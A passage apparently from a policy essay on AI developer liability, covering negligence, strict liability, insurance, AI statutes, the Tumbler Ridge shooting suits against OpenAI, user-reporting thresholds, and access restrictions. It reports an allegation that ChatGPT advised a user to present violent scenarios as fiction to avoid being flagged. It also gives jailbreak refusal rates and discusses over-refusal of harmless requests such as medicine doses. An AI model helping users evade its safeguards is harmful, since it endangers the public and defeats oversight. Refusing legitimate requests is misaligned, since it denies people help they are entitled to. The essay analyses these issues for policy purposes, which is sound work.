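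The Hand test gives a dollar of the developer's money the same weight as a dollar's worth of other people's lives. Anyone who accepts the argument from harm may find this too lenient, since that argument makes the developer's own costs a weak excuse. On that view, the developer might have to buy the $20 million safeguard even at the lower probability. There is no similar reason to discount the biologists' losses, because they have done nothing wrong and patients may die if a vaccine comes late.

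### Probabilities that nobody knows

A shipping company can find out how often barges break loose, but no comparable record exists for AI-assisted attacks that kill 100,000 people. Current evidence is hardly enough to tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, did not even establish whether models helped novices.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, observe that tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at a task in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the situation as Knightian uncertainty, meaning that we don't know how likely or how severe the harms would be, and our list of possible harms is incomplete.

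We can still use the Hand test to work out how likely the attack would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. In the invented example, leaving the biologists aside, the test requires the $2 million safeguard if the added probability is above 1 in 250,000, and the $20 million one if it is above 1 in 25,000. A developer that cannot state a probability may still be confident that it lies above or below one of these thresholds. Cheap precautions pass the test on almost any plausible estimate, so disagreements about the numbers should mostly affect expensive ones.

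The burden of proof matters a great deal. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors want developers to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits with a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the safeguards deal with them. In an ordinary negligence suit, the plaintiff has to show that the developer was careless, and may struggle even to find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test models. Some of these former employees probably still own shares in those companies, and their organisations depend on the companies for access to the models.

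Hindsight may help the plaintiff. A jury that has just heard about 100,000 deaths will find it hard to believe that the probability of the disaster was ever 1 in 100,000. This is a reason for developers to write down their estimates, and the reasoning behind them, before they release a model.

Courts also look at what others in the trade do, but common practice does not settle whether someone took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not having working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every major AI developer skipped the same safeguard, a court could still find that skipping it was unreasonable.

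### Losses larger than the company

A loss of $1 trillion would bankrupt almost any company. A company cannot lose more than it has, so any damage beyond the point of bankruptcy costs it nothing extra. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a hypothetical developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety regimes. The costs and risks below are his, and the two columns on the right were calculated by multiplication.

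| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to the developer if it must always pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The Hand test clearly requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced regime and prevents an additional $800 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, where the developer must pay for any harm whether or not it was careless, its cheapest option is the basic regime, at $60 million including the expected loss.

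Negligence can do better, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and avoid liability, which is less than $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, depending on how closely the courts' standard of care follows the reduction in risk. His numbers support this only for the advanced regime, because avoiding liability cannot be worth $200 million to a developer whose expected loss is $100 million if it does nothing. If courts insisted on the comprehensive regime, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic one and accept the risk of liability, so a demanding standard could produce less safety than a moderate one.

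Liability can also have perverse effects. A developer that has already caused a ruinous disaster has little left to lose while the case goes through the courts, so it may take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A developer that expects to be sued has a reason not to investigate dangers, because what its staff write down may be shown to a jury. This is especially worrying in AI, where the public relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

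### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Most scholars who write about AI liability nevertheless favour strict liability or a mixture of strict liability and negligence. One reason is that victims would no longer have to prove a breach of duty. Tran points out that victims are at a disadvantage when they seek compensation, because AI systems are opaque and many companies contribute to them. Another reason is that a developer that pays for all the harm it causes has to consider whether a release is worthwhile, not only whether it took enough care.

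Nuclear power is the usual precedent. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes making developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable, which reduces litigation. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay by itself, and it would have to carry insurance.

The main argument against strict liability is that it would discourage useful services. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a reason to make the model teach less well. Similarly, a developer might make its model refuse to tell anyone the safe dose of a common medicine because a few people would use the answer to harm themselves. The developer would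 bear all the costs of the model's answers but receive only part of the benefits, most of which go to users and other people.

Some supporters of strict liability answer that the government could subsidise activities that benefit the public. But a general subsidy would make the developer richer and leave it with the same reason to refuse the question about the medicine. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that reason, and it is hard to see how a government could administer one. Ramakrishnan seems right about this.

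Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would avoid the problem of the programming tutor. Ramakrishnan objects to this version too. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what their customers do with them, and they do not count an activity as abnormally dangerous once it is common. A legislature could change both rules, so these objections matter only if courts impose the liability. He also doubts that anyone can say where abnormally dangerous capabilities begin. A model that can attack a power grid by itself may qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated software should, because defenders need that skill too and publishing such a model may sometimes be best for everyone. This objection is strongest in cybersecurity. In biology, a legislature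 might be able to define the dangerous capabilities in a short list.

Even the narrow version leaves the problem of the judgment-proof developer, which compulsory insurance is supposed to solve. An insurer that stands to lose money can inspect the developer, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it unless it adopts certain safeguards. But insured companies have less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay. Trout finds examples of insurers funding safety research and enforcing safety codes, but also of insurers charging too little in order to win customers or encouraging box-ticking. He expects insurance to make AI developers safer only if the law is designed carefully. He thinks it should require cover for catastrophes rather than routine losses, encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly, and forbid each developer to use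 an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.

An insurer's financial interest in preventing a disaster is limited to the amount it would have to pay. Suppose an insurer covers $20 billion of the $1 trillion loss in the first invented example. At the lower probability, it expects to pay out $200,000 a year, so halving the risk saves it $100,000. At the higher probability, halving the risk saves it $1 million. Both savings are less than $2 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on the $2 million safeguard, although the Hand test requires it at either probability.

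The state sometimes covers losses from nuclear accidents beyond what private insurers will pay. Tran asks what would justify using public money to back a private technology this way, particularly one that does not clearly provide a public good. If the state did so, taxpayers would carry most of the risk, and the state would need its own way to make developers careful.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, instead proposes shielding developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over what users do with their models. These developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model and for breaches of statutes. Under a weaker version, they would only be presumed not liable, and victims could try to prove otherwise. Under full protection, the widow could not sue a participating developer in tort, so the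 public would depend on the private overseers to demand enough care.

### What statutes add

Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard against alternatives but concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some of this. (Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.) The table shows their laws as of December 2026.

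| Measure | Scope | Trigger | Main duties | Date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; some duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Release of a new model; a critical safety incident | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
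| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Development or release of a covered model; a safety incident | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models that could do harm on a large scale, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A model meets the criteria; a serious incident | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report incidents | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
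| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Signing | Detailed measures for meeting the Act's duties | Published in July 2025 | None of its own |

The two American laws mainly require developers to disclose how they deal with catastrophic risks, and largely let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that published a weak framework and followed it might comply with SB 53 and still be negligent. The legislature seems to have expected more, since it wrote in the act's findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A published framework may help the widow, because she can show the jury what the developer promised to do.

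SB 53 barely addresses attacks that fail. In cases of misuse, it generally requires developers to report an incident only after a catastrophic risk has led to harm. If a developer bans a user who is plotting to attack a reservoir before he reaches it, the developer probably has nothing to report under the act.

The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, not just describe what they do about them. The Act states this duty in general terms, and the code of practice gives the details. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with general duties while the risks are poorly understood, provided that regulators supervise developers closely. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Act pays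 relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the code demands extensive measures against it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but those are separate from the duties in the table.

A single fine under SB 53 is less than the cost of the cheaper safeguard in the invented example. But the EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, and it can also restrict the model.

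The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, has no penalties and cannot be enforced in court. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions would give promises of this kind some legal force. A legislature could make a developer pay more than the victim's losses if it negligently harmed someone and had not hired independent experts to look for that type of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable, which would matter even if the company was bankrupt. He suggests similar penalties for a developer that left out a safeguard that a comparable company already used. Even without new legislation, a developer that signed the accord and then skipped the audit would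 struggle to persuade a jury that the audit was too burdensome.

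## Monitoring users and reporting threats

A developer that runs its own model can see what users write, and some users write about killing people. The developer then has to decide whether closing the account is enough or it should also make a referral, meaning a report to the police or another authority on its own initiative. The general rules of negligence do not answer this question, because a developer whose model refused to help may have done nothing to cause the danger. A school shooting in Canada has brought the issue before a court.

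### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report her. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police.

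On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school. She injured 27 other people and killed herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account she had been using, and gave it to the police.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and other reports made the ban public on 21 February. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to* (2026), threatened to legislate if the company did not quickly improve its safety protocols. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it found it today. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised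 to the town. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

Families, survivors and witnesses sued OpenAI and Altman in California. They filed thirty of the suits in early September, after mediation failed. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for walking away from the mediation. On 21 September the province and the local school district filed their own suit, accusing OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". Among other things, they want OpenAI to pay for a new school.

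OpenAI admits that its system flagged the account, that people reviewed it, that nobody told the police and that its checks for returning users missed the second account. It denies that it owed the victims a legal duty to act differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. The plaintiffs allege that two of the reviewers considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, but that the company's leaders overruled them. The families' lawyers also allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", and that it tells people whose accounts it has closed how to come back.

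Other allegations concern ChatGPT's own answers, which British Columbia claims reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent thoughts. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that OpenAI closed her first account after she discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. On her second account, the magazine reported, ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI counters that she sent about three messages a day from November 2025, down from about 30, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

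By early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable. OpenAI had asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. It had also asked to move the cases to British Columbia, where damages would probably be much lower. The province replied that the most important evidence is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on the move for 17 December.

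On 3 December, however, the judge did reject most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the complaints were to become public on 8 December with most of their redactions removed, while the parties negotiated over what to black out in the full logs. OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy.

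The province claims in its suit that one "telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. That may be true, but almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and if officers from the RCMP, Canada's federal police force, had visited in June, they might have found nothing they could act on. The plaintiffs will have to prove both that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

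### The duty to warn in *Tarasoff*

American law does not generally require people to warn a stranger that someone else is dangerous. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told his psychologist at a university clinic that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

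The court held that a therapist may have to take reasonable care to protect the victim. Under that decision and the California law that followed it, a plaintiff needs roughly three things:

1. **Special relationship:** the defendant was the dangerous person's therapist, or had some comparable relationship with that person or the victim.
2. **Serious danger:** the defendant concluded, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that the person was likely to be violent.
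3. **Identifiable victim:** the threat was against someone whom the defendant could reasonably have identified.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the victims, relies on this duty in his suit. OpenAI's lawyers reply that the company, Altman and ChatGPT are not licensed psychotherapists. That probably defeats a claim under the rule for therapists, but courts can recognise other special relationships. In 2018, the same California court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom, partly because students depend on universities and universities control the setting. Similarly, some users depend heavily on chatbots, and OpenAI controls who has an account.

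On the other hand, a relationship with hundreds of millions of people is hardly special. It is more plausible that a special relationship begins only when trained staff have read a user's conversations and are deciding what to do about that person, which happens to few users. Even then, the reviewer isn't treating the user, who may not know the reviewer exists.

A therapist judging whether a patient poses a serious danger has met the patient and belongs to a profession with standards for assessing risk, although even therapists predict violence poorly. OpenAI's reviewers had only text, some of which may have been fantasy. The plaintiffs' best evidence of serious danger, if they can prove it, is that the reviewers themselves thought the threat was credible. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is less useful to them, because federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs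 prove negligence by pointing to improvements made after the injury. But O'Leary wrote only 16 days after the shooting that OpenAI had started revising its criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes were probably made before the shooting. The plaintiffs could then ask why OpenAI hadn't applied the new criteria to accounts it had already closed.

The requirement of an identifiable victim is the hardest for them to meet. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The California court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened anyone in particular. Someone who talks about attacking a mall, and later attacks a school, is even further from naming a victim. Other courts have been less strict. *Lipari v. Sears* (1980) concerned a psychiatric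 patient who fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub. A federal court in Nebraska refused to limit the duty to victims whom the therapist could have identified.

There is little moral reason to require an identifiable victim when the duty is to call the police. A therapist can't warn an unknown person, but the police can investigate a threat against a crowd. A threat to kill many people at random is also worse than a threat to kill one.

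The plaintiffs can avoid these difficulties if ChatGPT made the danger worse. A duty to protect others requires a special relationship only when the defendant did not create or increase the danger. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or taught her to evade its safeguards, the claim rests on the argument from harm, and the ordinary duty of care may apply. The suits therefore depend heavily on what the logs contain.

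It is also uncertain whether duties to warn save lives. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 paper and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have told their therapists less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and it did not observe either response directly, but both are possible with chatbots too.

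### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff review flagged conversations and their context, and can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk" to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not stated a target, a weapon or a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

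The last point is an improvement, since even people planning an attack may never tell a chatbot where or when. But "imminent" is still a strict standard. If OpenAI took the word literally, it would have no reason to refer someone who says in June that he will attack a school in February.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The company claims that these reports of imminent threats helped to stop violent plans, according to Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome, no figure for earlier quarters and no way to check the total. We therefore can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous, or whether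 referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on these matters in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months.

Referrals differ from requests, in which a government asks for a user's data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. For these requests, OpenAI's policy for governments requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

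### A few plotters among a billion users

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless people if plotters are rare enough. In an invented example, 1.2 billion people use a chatbot and 120 of them are plotting to kill. An automated filter catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff then review the flagged accounts and pass on 90% of the plotters and 1% of the harmless users.

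| Stage | Plotters | Harmless users | Chance that a given person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 119 | About 1.2 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After the review | 107 | About 12,000 | About 1 in 113 |

The developer can afford the review. If each flagged account takes ten minutes, 1.2 million of them take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people. It is harder to decide what to do about the 12,000 harmless users who are still flagged afterward. If the developer refers everyone still flagged, the police will investigate more than 100 innocent people for each plotter.

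The referrals could still be worthwhile. If one in ten of the 107 plotters would otherwise kill eight people, and the police would stop half of those attacks, the referrals would save about 43 lives. At $10 million a life, the benefit is about $35,000 for each person referred. A polite conversation on the doorstep usually costs much less than that, but an armed raid on an innocent family may cost more. So whether a developer should refer people at these odds depends partly on how the police treat them.

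Adding another review with the same error rates would leave 96 plotters and only 120 harmless users if its mistakes were independent of the earlier ones, but reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If the filter and one reviewer have flagged a novelist's notes for a murder scene as a threat, the next reviewer probably will too. New evidence, such as whether the person has just bought a gun, would help more, but the police are more likely to have it than the developer.

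Better filters also reduce false alarms. OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A flagged image was therefore roughly twice as likely to be abusive. A similar improvement in the example would still leave more than 50 harmless people for each plotter. OpenAI makes 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year, so it seems to apply a much stricter standard than the imaginary reviewers do. That standard probably spares many innocent people, but it may miss more plotters.

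### Whether the law should require reports

Banks and online services already have to report some suspected crimes. The figures below are for the United States, except for the number of child abuse reports, which includes cases worldwide.

| | Suspicious transactions | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Banks and other financial institutions | Online services |
| Trigger for the duty | For banks, generally knowledge or reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves crime | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material |
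| Duty to search | Yes, through a monitoring programme | No |
| Reports | About 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023 | 20.5 million in 2024 |
| Known usefulness | Police followed up a median of 4% in a survey of 19 large banks | By some estimates, 5 to 8% lead to an arrest |

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published the 4% figure in 2018. The figure probably understates the value of the reports, because investigators can search the government's database without telling the bank. But banks have a reason to report too much, since regulators may punish them for a missed report and rarely for a useless one. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that excessive fines can make such a system less informative, because the important reports become harder to find among the rest.

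In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found a similar problem with reports of child abuse material. Many reports lacked essential details, and police struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. Some of those reports lead to children being rescued, so the low arrest rate does not justify abolishing the system. But it suggests that a new reporting duty would achieve little without enough staff to read the reports.

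OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its rate of referrals for violence. The difference is partly due to the kind of evidence. Possessing an abusive image is itself a crime, and software can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, whereas a conversation about a shooting is usually lawful and its importance depends on what the user intends.

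The duty to report abuse material also shows how a law can reward companies for not looking for what they must report. Facebook made 17.8 million reports in 2023, while Apple made 267. Apple searched far less of what its customers stored and sent, and differences in customers' behavior surely don't explain so large a gap. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely on facts that OpenAI knows only because it monitors its users. If OpenAI loses because its staff read the conversations, another developer may conclude that its own staff should read fewer conversations.

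A law could reduce this problem by requiring reasonable monitoring as well as reporting, and by protecting companies from suits over reports they make in good faith. American banking law does both. In the United States, though, requiring chatbot companies to monitor users might make prosecutions harder. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a court might treat a company that the government forces to search as the government's agent. Defendants could then try to have the evidence excluded. This is a major reason the American law on abuse material does not require companies to search for it.

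American legislators have considered wider reporting duties before. In 2015, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed requiring internet companies to report terrorist activity they knew about. The See Something, Say Something Online Act, first introduced in 2020, would also have covered other serious crimes, with reports modelled on the suspicious-activity reports that banks file. Congress passed neither proposal. State governments are now using lawsuits instead. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, partly over claims that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings.

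In Canada, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urges the government to bring consumer chatbots under a new law on online harms. CIPPIC, a legal clinic that works on internet policy, argues that enforceable duties are necessary because OpenAI has made promises without explaining how it will keep them. British Columbia wants the Criminal Code changed so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their products.

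Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The suspected crime only has to be likely, not imminent. It isn't clear that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted information, but if it does, OpenAI's threshold for reporting European users may be too high to comply.

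On balance, there is a strong case for some legal duty to report a user when trained staff have reviewed the account and concluded that the user is a credible threat to life. Few users meet that standard, the evidence is as good as a developer is likely to get, and calling the police takes little effort. A duty to report everyone whom a filter flags would overwhelm the police and expose many innocent people to scrutiny.

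### Privacy, speech and unfair suspicion

OpenAI has cited users' privacy as a reason for caution, and it is a serious one, but privacy law probably did not prevent a referral in June 2025. The U.S. Stored Communications Act, which limits when some services may disclose messages, has an exception for emergencies that threaten life. Judge Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. British Columbia also says that OpenAI's privacy policy for users in Canada allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

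The moral objection is stronger. People tell chatbots about fantasies and resentments that they would never mention to a neighbour, and almost none of them will hurt anyone. Talking may help some of them. If they expect the police to read the conversation, they may stop talking or switch to a service that nobody monitors. A 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, though most of those readers were presumably just curious.

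False suspicion can harm people even when the police behave well. In 2022, *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

These mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by others. A filter for violent threats could similarly wrongly flag slang, song lyrics or the English of a non-native speaker. People with mental illnesses are at particular risk, because they may say alarming things without meaning them and may react badly when police arrive.

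These objections support making referrals carefully rather than not at all. Human review, a record of the reasons and a way to appeal would protect some innocent people. Developers also have milder options. ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI also alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence. However, Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, found that ChatGPT's alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders reached parents late or never.

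### From shootings to plots of mass killing

A person planning a biological attack would probably be harder to notice than Van Rootselaar. Future shooters often talk about violence, whereas someone trying to grow a virus may ask only the questions that vaccine researchers ask. Developers also have fewer past cases to learn the warning signs from, so their filters would probably be less accurate.

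The higher stakes partly compensate for this. Suppose that one user among 1.2 billion is preparing such an attack, with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 100,000 people. The developer's filter and reviewers have a 50% chance of flagging him, and they also flag 12,000 harmless users. If an investigation would stop him, referring everyone flagged would save 500 lives on average, a benefit worth over $400,000 per person referred. That is more than ten times the benefit in the earlier example, even though each person is far less likely to be a plotter. The figures are guesses, but they show why a low chance of guilt need not rule out an inquiry. The inquiry should usually begin discreetly, for example by checking whether the user really works at the laboratory he mentions.

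A threshold of imminent harm works poorly for biological plots. A shooter can act the same afternoon, while a biological attack may take months of preparation, much of it lawful. By the time the danger is imminent, the attacker may already have the pathogen. Developers should therefore require less imminence before reporting when the possible harm is greater. Anthropic seems to have done something like this in the mosquito-virus case, where it told governments about the platform without claiming that the scientists intended harm.

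Who should receive a report depends on the threat. A local police officer can ask a teenager's parents whether there are guns in the house, but is unlikely to know whether a question about growing viruses is suspicious. Reports about such questions should go to a national body with its own biologists, chemists and security experts. That body could also compare reports from several developers, in case a plotter has divided his questions among their models.

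Some plotters will be working for a government, so reporting them to the police in their own country would achieve nothing or would warn them that the developer had noticed. The developer should instead tell the likely targets and the states that can protect them. Anthropic did part of this when it notified the organisations that the spy group GTG-1002 had attacked.

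## Withholding models and capabilities from users

Besides referring users to the police after they have had access to a model, a developer can decide in advance how much of the model each person may use. These limits hinder plotters whom nobody has noticed, which is especially useful against biological plots, but they also hinder many people who have done nothing suspicious.

### Five ways to withhold

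The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the strictest.

| Measure | What it stops | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing some requests | Dangerous answers, unless the user can trick the model | Legitimate users whose work looks dangerous |
| Verifying users | Anonymous plotters, and banned users who open new accounts | People who cannot or would rather not prove who they are |
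| Staged access: releasing a model or capability first, or only, to vetted users | Misuse by anyone outside the vetted group | Everyone outside the group, including people who defend computer systems |
| Keeping weights closed | Removal of the safeguards, and use that the developer cannot see | Researchers who want to study or change the model, and users who need to run it on their own machines |
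| Not releasing the model | All outside use, unless someone steals the weights | Everyone who would have benefited |

The order is only approximate, because most users never notice that a model's weights are closed, whereas verification is a nuisance for everyone who goes through it. But the three milder measures depend on closed weights, since anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing requests and share it with people the developer would have turned down.

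Refusals alone don't block every dangerous request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also runs separate filters and monitors accounts, so the actual chance should be lower.

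Refusals hinder the people who protect computer systems. Defenders often have to write code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous, just as an attacker would. Many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI verifies users and then refuses fewer of their requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the company's general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work. On a test of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% in its ordinary form and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained model, complied with 95.0%. A plotter who gets through the vetting for Daybreak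 Red therefore has a tool that refuses few such requests. The vetting includes identity checks and legal attestations, and since September 2026 individuals have also needed a hardware security key.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* opens only the lowest tier to individuals, and new applicants for the highest go through an in-depth review with the US government. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, so it could turn down an honest security team because of the country the team works in.

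Some users need only a model's results. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model. A list of flaws would still be useful to someone scanning stolen code, but they couldn't ask the model to write the attack.

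### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds for stronger safeguards in advance. This is supposed to keep the decision to strengthen safeguards from depending on how much a company wants to sell a model it has just finished. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

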